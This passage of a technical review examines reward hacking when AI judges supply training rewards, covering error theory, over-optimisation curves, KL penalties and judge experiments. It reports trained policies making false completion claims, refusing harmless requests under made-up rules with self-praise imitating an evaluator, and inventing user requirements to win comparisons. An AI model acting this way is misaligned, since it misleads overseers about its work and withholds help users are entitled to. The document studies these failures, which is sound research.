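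The successful small judges were all trained on work close to what they would assess. Yang and colleagues distilled theirs from runs on live websites, and SWE-RM was trained on software agents' work on similar issues. SeekJudge was trained on a wide range of applications, but fitting its scores to the programs' labels adapted them to the three sets of tasks. A developer who wants to use a small judge in a new setting may therefore have to collect runs and labels there first, which adds to the judge's cost.

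The training runs were also short. Seventy-five steps were enough to reveal CUAJudge's flaws, so a short run can rule out a bad judge, but it is less useful for confirming that a judge is good. The gap between SeekJudge's pass rate and the programs' was already widening when Wan and colleagues stopped training, and a run several times as long could have shown whether it levels off.

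## Theory: what optimisation does to a judge's errors

The kind of mistakes a judge makes determines whether the gap between its pass rate and the true success rate levels off or keeps growing. Mistakes unrelated to the agent's behaviour mostly slow training down. If a particular behaviour triggers the mistakes, training can make that behaviour more common, even if it is rare at first.

### Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour

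Suppose a judge gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It accepts true successes at rate $t$ and failures at rate $f$, and nothing else about the run affects its verdict. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,t + (1-p)\,f = f + (t-f)\,p.$$

With $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time receives an average reward of 0.50, and one that succeeds 60% of the time receives 0.65. Both averages are higher than the success rate, but the agent can raise its reward only by succeeding more often, as is true whenever $t$ is greater than $f$. If they are equal, the reward carries no information about success, and if $f$ is greater, training favours failure.

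In the earlier example of four failed hotel bookings, the judge mistakenly accepted one attempt, which made a false report more likely. If that error had been purely random, attempts that honestly reported failure would benefit from such errors just as often in other groups.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) works out how such errors affect GRPO. On average, a success gets an advantage $J/\sigma$ higher than a failure, where $J = t - f$ (Youden's index) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Even purely random errors shrink this difference most on hard tasks. For the agent that succeeds 40% of the time, the difference is $0.75/0.50 = 1.5$, compared with 2.04 under a perfect judge, a loss of about a quarter. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the difference falls from 4.59 to 1.76, a loss of more than 60%.

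The analysis predicts that the failure rate eventually falls towards zero whenever $J$ is positive, and that noise affects only the speed, though the delay can be long. Late in training with a perfect judge, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square of the training time. If the judge sometimes rejects real successes, it is inversely proportional to the training time itself. Reaching a 1% failure rate then takes about ten times as long as reaching 10%, rather than about three times.

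Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative. But according to the survey by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy at the end of training was about 15 or 16% with $J = 0.3$, depending on which kind of error dominated, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards.

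*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports smaller losses. With false acceptances and false rejections both at 5%, the trained model's best score on unit tests was 0.892. At 30% each it was 0.869, and at 50% each, where the verdicts carry no information, it was 0.781. If 0.781 is roughly what the model reaches without a useful reward, the judge with 30% error rates preserved about four fifths of the improvement achieved with 5% error rates. Most of these figures come from the best checkpoint of a single run, so small differences mean little.

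This tolerance isn't universal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which an eight-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. They also note that with a KL penalty, noise can lower the final result as well as delay it, because the reward signal weakens while the penalty stays the same.

Real errors can be as harmless as random ones if the policy doesn't learn to trigger them more often. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow during training. Three unrelated models already wrote the same characteristic wrong programs before any training.

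### Errors that the agent can trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random errors as those that depend only on whether an output is correct. Systematic errors also depend on something else in the task or the output, such as a keyword. A policy can change its outputs, so it can also change how often systematic errors occur. Most mistakes by judges of agents are probably systematic. The reruns by Sun, Cheng and colleagues suggest this too, since few verdicts changed although many of the judges were often wrong.

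Suppose the agent with the 40% success rate sometimes stops early and writes a detailed claim that it has finished. The judge still has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$ on honest attempts, but it accepts these false claims 70% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.50 on average. A false claim earns 0.70 and never succeeds. If a share $s$ of the runs are false claims, then

$$\text{judge's pass rate} = 0.50 + 0.20\,s, \qquad \text{true success rate} = 0.40\,(1-s).$$

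As the agent moves from honest attempts to false claims, its pass rate rises from 50% to 70% and its success rate falls from 40% to zero.

A test on recorded runs would hardly reveal the problem. If 2% of those runs were false claims, the judge's accuracy would fall only from 86.0% to 84.9%. Youden's index, $J$, doesn't reveal it either. Even when every run is a false claim, the judge accepts only 70% of failures and would still accept 95% of successes, so $J$ is 0.25. The theory for random errors predicts steady learning at that value. The prediction fails here because the theory assumes that the judge accepts all failures equally often, and that the policy can shift towards success just by repeating what worked. The second assumption is wrong because an agent can't choose to complete a hard task the way it can choose to write a false claim.

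*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account. A judge compresses many different behaviours into a few scores, so it may give a valid proof and an invented one the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever proof is easier to produce.

Training won't necessarily favour false claims. Honest attempts earn more than 0.70 on average once they succeed more than two thirds of the time, so the same judge could be safe for a strong agent but harmful for a weak one. Training also reinforces real successes, which earn 0.95. The outcome therefore depends on whether the agent reaches that success rate before false claims replace the honest attempts it learns from.

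In experiments with arithmetic problems, Egashira and colleagues found that random errors and systematic rejection of correct answers only delayed training, while systematic acceptance of wrong answers could stall it or destroy the policy's performance. Gupta and Joshi note that no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' yet covers exploitable errors under GRPO.

### The over-optimisation curves

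Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Buying enough quality ratings from people would have been too expensive, so they used a reference reward model with six billion parameters as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised policies based on GPT-3 against the smaller models and tracked the reference model's score.

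They measured the amount of optimisation as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. The term with $a$ describes the initial gain, and the term with $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it.

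On the best-of-$n$ curve with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the true reward is 0.8 at $d = 1$, peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, and falls back to zero by $d = 5$. The reward model's own score would probably keep rising through much of this decline.

Best-of-$n$ sampling would be unlikely to get that far. Its KL divergence is about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the true reward would peak at about 1,400 samples per prompt and return to zero at about 200 billion. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 samples, which would still leave a true reward of 1.16 with these constants. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, its curve peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$ and returns to zero at $d = 7.4$. But the same $d$ doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods, since reinforcement learning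 moved much further from the starting policy for a similar gain.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They don't attribute the decline to independent noise, because such noise would reduce the gain in quality without reversing it. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then an output that scores two points above average is on average one point better, so selecting for high scores still raises quality.

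Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their scores remained useful for longer. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were little better than chance. Policy size made little difference to where the peak occurred, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

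$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, moving further from the starting policy brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. Additional data raises the limit slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and small scalar reward models fitted this formula well, but for the smallest reward model a plain $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they didn't test reinforcement learning.

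### What may not apply to judges that write text

Both projects used scalar reward models, but the general pattern also appears without them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It measured quality by win rates that GPT-4 assigned.

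The formulas may not transfer directly to a generative judge, for several reasons. A pass-or-fail verdict has a ceiling, unlike a scalar score, which can keep rising. Once the judge accepts nearly every output, GRPO has almost nothing left to reinforce, so quality may stop changing instead of continuing to fall. A judge that reads instructions may also be persuaded by text in the output. Gao and colleagues say their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warn that the curves may not hold for stronger policies.

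Their reward models were also trained on labels from the same reference model that measured the results, so the curves show the effects of learning those labels imperfectly, but not the effects of any difference between the labels and what people want. The policies wrote single answers, so the experiments didn't cover a judge that misses one step in a long agent run. Raychev and colleagues, among others, have since studied over-optimisation against generative judges directly.

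### Why a KL penalty may not help

A KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to outputs that the reward model can assess. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly with their size than any exponential decay.

Suppose the probability that an output's error exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs, and their average size is 1,500. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 outputs gains about the same reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. By making the errors ever rarer and larger, the policy can keep this gain while the KL divergence shrinks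 towards zero. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so their average quality hardly changes. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that ordinary training would find them.

The result doesn't apply to bounded scores, such as pass-or-fail verdicts or scores from 0 to 9, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If a judge's scores lie between 0 and 1, changing one output in 10,000 can raise the average reward by at most 0.0001. Even the two scalar reward models they tested showed no clear sign of heavy tails. They searched for token sequences with extreme rewards, but using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

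However, a bounded score doesn't make the penalty sufficient. Kwa and colleagues' positive result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, and false completion claims violate that condition. Suppose 2% of the agent's runs are false claims at the start of training, and training can change that share but not how often the agent's honest attempts succeed. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, the probability of each kind of run under the best policy is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the average reward for that kind of run. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.70 give the following outcomes.

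| Penalty weight $\beta$ | False claims | True success rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 5% | 38% | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 13% | 35% | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 0.1% | 3.9 |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would also limit how far the agent can move towards useful new behaviour. The agent abandons honest work almost entirely at a KL divergence of 3.9, while the best-of-$n$ curve above doesn't peak until 6.25. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that how far a policy has moved isn't enough to rank the danger, because the policy may find an exploitable error close to where it started.

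Gao and colleagues also found little evidence that the KL penalty is a remedy. At any given KL divergence, the true reward was about the same with or without the penalty, so adding it had much the same effect as stopping training early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when the scores for a policy's likely outputs barely vary, even if the reward model ranks all outputs correctly. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times as large.

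To test this, the researchers compressed a reference reward model's scores without changing their order. They compared it with five ordinary reward models, which correctly ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs. After a few passes through the data, the policy trained on the perfectly accurate but compressed scores had improved less than policies trained on the less accurate models. Early in training, one ordinary reward model worked better than the reference itself. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the ordinary models and sometimes fell.

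GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes part of this problem, but it can't separate tied scores, which are common with pass-or-fail judges. If a judge accepts 99% of a policy's outputs and each group has eight outputs, every output passes in 92% of groups. At a pass rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical verdicts.

High variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. In a second experiment with publicly available reward models, the one whose scores varied most produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match. A judge that systematically accepts false claims can have the same effect. If it passes 70% of false claims but only 20% of honest failures, it gives the agent a clear signal to prefer false claims.

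## Experiments with a stronger model standing in for the truth

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. Researchers have since used the same design with judges that write text. Two studies from 2026 used it to compare reasoning and non-reasoning judges as sources of reward and got opposite results.

A stronger model, the reference judge, labels the training data for smaller judges and later scores the policies trained with those judges. If a policy's score from the small judge rises while its score from the reference judge falls, the policy is probably exploiting mistakes that only the small judge makes.

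### Policies trained on non-reasoning judges

Liu and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference judge. It scored, from 0 to 9, answers to a broad mix of user requests. They used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score.

The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps on about 117,000 requests held out from the judges' training. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 further requests.

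Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on. The reference judge's score rose at first and then fell, while the training reward stayed high. With larger training judges, the reference judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but it still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge. With the smallest, it dropped very low.

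### Policies trained on reasoning judges

The reasoning judges had more to learn from. Liu and colleagues first trained them to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning text along with its scores. They then applied GRPO, with a reward of −1 for an invalid score and otherwise

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81},$$

where $s$ is the reference judge's score and $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's. A judge that gives 6 instead of 8 still earns 0.95, and one that gives 0 instead of 9 earns nothing. This second stage mainly fixed the format. After the first stage, 5 to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for instance because the text never stopped, and GRPO reduced that share to below 1%.

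Policies trained on the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also ended with nearly the maximum training reward, but this time their scores from the reference judge, which has about 120 billion parameters, kept rising too. By that measure, even the judge with 4 billion parameters could be used for training in place of the reference judge.

However, the reference judge's score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, as it would if the model being trained had discovered a trick rather than gradually become a better writer.

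In the 100 or so outputs that the researchers inspected, the Llama policy consistently refused harmless requests. It cited a rule that it had made up to fit each request, added text to suggest that the answer had ended, and then praised its own refusal as if an evaluator had written the praise. The reference judge accepted the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a high score.

The judge's prompt already included an instruction to score text very poorly if it was crafted to get a high score, because similar tricks had appeared in preliminary experiments. Liu and colleagues rewrote the prompt several times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still missed it.

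The trick also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing requests, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3, 89.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 18.6% for an ordinary Qwen3-4B. On its 500 hard requests, which include programming and mathematics, the Llama policy scored 39.1%. The two Qwen policies scored much lower than the Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models.

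In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the Llama policy with an eight-billion-parameter judge that compared pairs of answers. The reasoning version of this judge agreed with the reference judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning version on 90.0%. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to reward hacking. The policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts and 86.2% on its hard prompts, where it matched o3. Without the benchmark's style adjustment, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%.

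This policy learned to gain an advantage in comparisons by adding requirements that the user had never made and that its own answer met. The competing answer did not meet them, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

### What made the difference between the judges

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why some led to high scores from the reference judge. The table gives each judge's static agreement with the reference judge as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100. A value of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Large differences in score lower the value more than small ones.

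| Judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled | 85.9 | Score keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled | 89.3 | Score keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 4B, GRPO only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, GRPO only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
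| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | Reward hacking |

Static agreement doesn't explain the outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, while the distilled four-billion-parameter judge did not, although its agreement was nearly four points lower. The distilled judge's agreement was also less than a point higher than that of the version trained only with GRPO, which failed.

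Having a judge write a rationale is not enough to prevent these failures. The GRPO-only judges reasoned before each score, but they had developed their own reasoning instead of copying the reference judge's, and policies trained with them failed in much the same way as those trained with non-reasoning judges.

The rubrics were a way to test whether a non-reasoning judge could benefit from the reference judge's thinking in another form. For each request, the reference judge wrote a list of criteria, which the small judge received both during its own training and while scoring the policy. The rubrics raised the agreement of an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added only two points after fine-tuning and did not prevent reward hacking.

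To train the low- and medium-effort judges, the researchers distilled shorter reasoning from the same reference judge. Longer reasoning led to better policies, but this test was less controlled than the others. The low-effort judge had about 125,000 training examples instead of 164,000, because the researchers kept only those on which the reference judge gave the same score at low and high effort.

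Even with distillation, policies trained on a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters got worse late in training, though less than those trained on the non-reasoning judge of that size. An untuned Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge, soon gave the policies high rewards, while their scores from the reference judge improved little.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from supervision of its reasoning as well as its verdicts. The policies' outputs suggest a less favourable explanation. A small judge that copies the reference judge's reasoning probably copies its weaknesses too, so text that fools the small judge also gets a high score from the reference judge. A small judge that developed its own reasoning has different weaknesses, and the reference judge gives a low score to text that exploits them. If so, the distilled judges imitated the reference judge more closely but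 were not better rewards.

### A study in which non-reasoning judges did better

Raychev and colleagues studied short stories. Their reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which they fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. In each pair, the story with more votes counted as the better one. The judge gives a verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs.

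The reference judge then relabelled about 21,800 further pairs, which the researchers used to train small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to imitate the verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained with GRPO and rewarded for correct verdicts regardless of their reasoning. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and were trained with online DPO for about 460 steps.

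On the fixed pairs, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the non-reasoning ones at every size. As rewards, they usually did worse. The reference judge compared stories from different policies and training stages, and the researchers converted its choices to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Under this system, the probability that the reference judge prefers a story from policy $i$ to one from policy $j$ is

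$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}},$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. The table shows how far the best rating of each policy trained on a non-reasoning judge exceeded that of its counterpart. The last column converts the gap to a win rate with the formula.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of non-reasoning judge | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
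| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The non-reasoning judge led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The average lead was 126 points. The pattern is the same for the average of each run's five best ratings, where the mean lead was 107 points.

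These intervals understate the uncertainty because they reflect chance in the stored comparisons but not in training, and each setting had one training run per judge. Ratings could also swing widely within a run. In a separate comparison, the rating of a policy trained on an untuned reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542 points in ten steps. The eight settings are not independent either, because the same two judges with four billion parameters supplied the rewards in four of them. If the reasoning judge in that pair happened to turn out badly, it lowered half of the results.

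Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more points after their peak, an average of 130 by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. In one run, the policy over-optimised against a reasoning judge that had scored well on fixed data. Between steps 320 and 460, that judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 501.

More training can make a judge less useful. Raychev and colleagues saved a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages and trained a policy on each version. The judge's benchmark accuracy was 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy, so choosing the version with the highest score would have been a mistake.

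### Why the more accurate judge might teach worse

A short calculation in the same paper shows how accuracy and usefulness can come apart under DPO. For a pair of stories, let $\Delta$ be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the story that the reference judge prefers than that of the other story. If the small judge agrees with the reference judge, the loss is $\ell_+ = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. If it disagrees, the loss is $\ell_- = -\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. The difference between the two gradients is

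$$\nabla\ell_- - \nabla\ell_+ = \beta\,\nabla\Delta.$$

A wrong verdict pushes the update away from the reference judge's choice, and how far depends on the pair of stories. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects on a policy.

Discarding pairs with inconsistent verdicts also matters, because two judges can leave a policy with different pairs to learn from. The researchers meant to give the reasoning judges a bonus for being right in both orders. But the bonus doubled the reward of every correct verdict in a group, and GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the standard deviation. The reasoning judges therefore got no extra training against position bias, and a better training recipe might have narrowed the gap.

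Raychev and colleagues did not measure which pairs the judges got wrong during policy training, so neither explanation has direct support.

### Judge size and policy size

Both studies found that larger judges gave better rewards, at least among non-reasoning judges. For a policy with four billion parameters, Raychev and colleagues report best ratings of 1,488 with a non-reasoning judge of four billion parameters, 1,549 with one of eight billion and 1,719 with one of 14 billion. Ratings therefore kept rising even when the judge was larger than the policy. Among reasoning judges, however, the one with eight billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion (1,507 against 1,451).

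Larger policies also earned higher ratings. With a four-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, doubling the policy from four to eight billion parameters raised the best rating from 1,488 to 1,736, a larger gain than doubling the judge instead. With reasoning judges, doubling the judge helped more than doubling the four-billion-parameter policy. No simple rule for dividing a budget between policy and judge fits both results.

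Larger policies peaked sooner under the reasoning judges. The two smallest were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. A more capable policy may find a judge's weaknesses faster. But policy size made almost no difference in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), where policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same weak judge and exploited it to a similar degree.

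Other projects suggest that making the judge larger eventually stops helping. *RANGER* (2026) describes an agent that learns to find information in a graph, with rewards from prompted Mistral models. When trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge, the agent did worse than an existing method. It did much better with a 24-billion-parameter judge, and only slightly better still with a 128-billion-parameter one. The smallest judge also gave the most generous scores and the largest gave the strictest, which is consistent with the leniency weak judges show when scoring recorded agent runs.

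A medium-sized judge may be enough when the rubrics are written in advance, because applying given criteria is easier than deciding what a good answer should contain. In *QUBRIC* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter judge used as the reward was competitive with a 235-billion-parameter judge and with a proprietary Claude Sonnet model, which tended to reward longer answers.

A judge too small to write useful text can still supply useful rewards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and return a verdict without generating text. A probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained a better policy for science questions than an 8-billion-parameter generative judge did. Probes on larger models gave nearly all of a policy's answers the same high reward, which left GRPO less to learn from.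 Again, the judges' static accuracy did not predict how they ranked in usefulness for training.

### The KL penalty with generative judges

Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty would stop the reward hacking. They trained the Llama policy using rewards from the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, both without a penalty and with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The reference judge's scores showed a similar pattern of reward hacking at every weight. Gao and colleagues had found a similar result with scalar reward models.

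Raychev and colleagues varied $\beta$, which plays a similar role in DPO, from 0.1 down to 0.002. The weakest restraint produced the best policy, with a peak rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. But these runs lasted only 260 steps, and the reference judge's ratings were still improving. In a run that short, a strong restraint mostly slows useful learning and has little damage to prevent.

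*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that the penalty did help. The policies were small Qwen2.5 models trained on school mathematics, and the judge was an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the test problems before training. Without a penalty, it learned to confuse the judge with stray brackets and formatting tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5%, well below the 72.9% it reached when a checking program supplied the reward. For a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, the penalty made little difference (24.2% compared with 20.7%).

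The results are probably mixed because some exploits are more unusual than others. A policy that fills its answers with brackets and tags has moved far from its starting behaviour, so the KL penalty is large. A trick made of ordinary sentences, such as the false claims of completion in the previous section, can increase KL divergence much less. A developer can't know in advance which kind a policy will find.

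### How far the two studies conflict

The headline results look contradictory, but the studies differ in almost everything except the general design.

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General user requests | Short stories |
| Reference judge | Reasons before its score | Gives a verdict only |
| Source of its standard | Its own judgement, guided by a prompt | Votes on Reddit |
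| Training of reasoning judges | Distillation, then GRPO | GRPO only |
| Form of verdict | Mostly scores from 0 to 9 | Choice between two stories |
| Policy training | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps | Online DPO, about 460 steps |
| Main comparison | Course of the scores through to the end | Best ratings during training |

The most important difference between the two studies is how the reasoning judges learned to reason. Raychev and colleagues could not distil the reference judge's reasoning, because it produced none. They tried distilling the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B into a four-billion-parameter judge, but this gave a static accuracy of only 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO, so they used GRPO. Their reasoning judges are therefore roughly comparable to the GRPO-only judges in the other study, and both studies found that judges trained this way were poor rewards.

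A smaller disagreement is that such judges were about as bad as non-reasoning judges in one study and usually worse in the other. The choice of measure may explain part of this difference. Scoring judges by their policies' best rating during training favours those whose policies improve early, even if the policies later decline. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the non-reasoning judges also improved their policies at first, while policies trained on reasoning judges made most of their gains after step 700. Comparing the best scores from the first few hundred steps might have given a result much closer to the one for short stories.

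In both studies, the judges that did best worked most like the reference judge. In one, a reference judge that reasons gave high scores to policies trained on copies of its reasoning. In the other, a reference judge that only gives verdicts favoured policies trained on judges that also only give verdicts. Raychev and colleagues suggest that, on unfamiliar text, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they started from. Their non-reasoning judges and reference judge all began as Qwen3 models working in the same mode. Neither group reran its experiment with the other kind of reference judge, which would test whether these similarities affected the results.

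A third study, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), found no clear difference between judges that write a critique before the verdict and judges that give only a verdict. The researchers prompted two models to apply rubrics to answers on medicine and science, and used their judgments as rewards for policies with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B scored the results. Across 16 comparisons, the judges that wrote critiques did better in seven, worse in eight, and the same in one.

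Judges that gave the verdict first and the critique afterwards did best in 12 of the 16 cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a bad critique can lead to a wrong verdict when it comes first. This can't explain why asking for a critique afterwards beat asking for none, since neither verdict could depend on a critique. The wording of the prompt may be responsible, or chance, since many of the differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

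The same study includes another case of a less accurate judge producing better policies. When GPT-OSS-20B, the larger of the two judges, rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false, its accuracy fell in all four settings. But the resulting policies were better in seven of eight comparisons, probably because finer scores produced fewer ties.

Whether a judge reasons is therefore a poor predictor of its value as a reward. How it learned to reason and which reference judge is used to measure the result both matter more.

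### What a reference judge cannot show

A reference judge can reveal that a policy has exploited the small judge only if it doesn't also give inflated scores to the same text. A falling score from the reference judge is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem, but a rising score may mean either that the policy has improved or that it has learned to exploit both judges. Liu and colleagues could tell which had happened only by reading the outputs.

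The reference judge's agreement with people at the start also gives little assurance about its later ratings. The reference judge for short stories matched Reddit votes on 79% of pairs that people had written, but nobody has checked how well it matches human taste on stories from a policy trained for hundreds of steps. In one setting, the reference judge rated the policy trained on a non-reasoning judge highest at a point in training when 94% of that policy's stories began with the same line.

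Raychev and colleagues made one check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared the best-rated stories from policies trained with non-reasoning judges and policies trained with reasoning judges, and preferred the non-reasoning group's stories in 42 of 80 cases (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 41.7% to 63.1%). The check therefore doesn't show which kind of judge trains the better policy. The non-reasoning group won 17 of 40 comparisons when the training judges had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion.

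The researchers call the check inconclusive, but it gives some indication of the effect's size. In those two settings, the reference judge's ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82%, or about 60 wins in 80 comparisons. The second judge found only 42. At least part of the lead in the main results seems to depend on which model judges. The second judge used a different rubric and saw each pair in only one order, so it isn't a better standard of truth than the reference judge.

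Using several reference judges reduces dependence on any one of them. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to check policies trained on rubrics for medical and scientific questions. Of the two training judges, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both fields.

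Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria for which a policy had newly gained credit were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the reward, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, without an upward trend. So gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues treated as the truth, is a much safer reward than a weak judge, but it still gives a good deal of undeserved credit.

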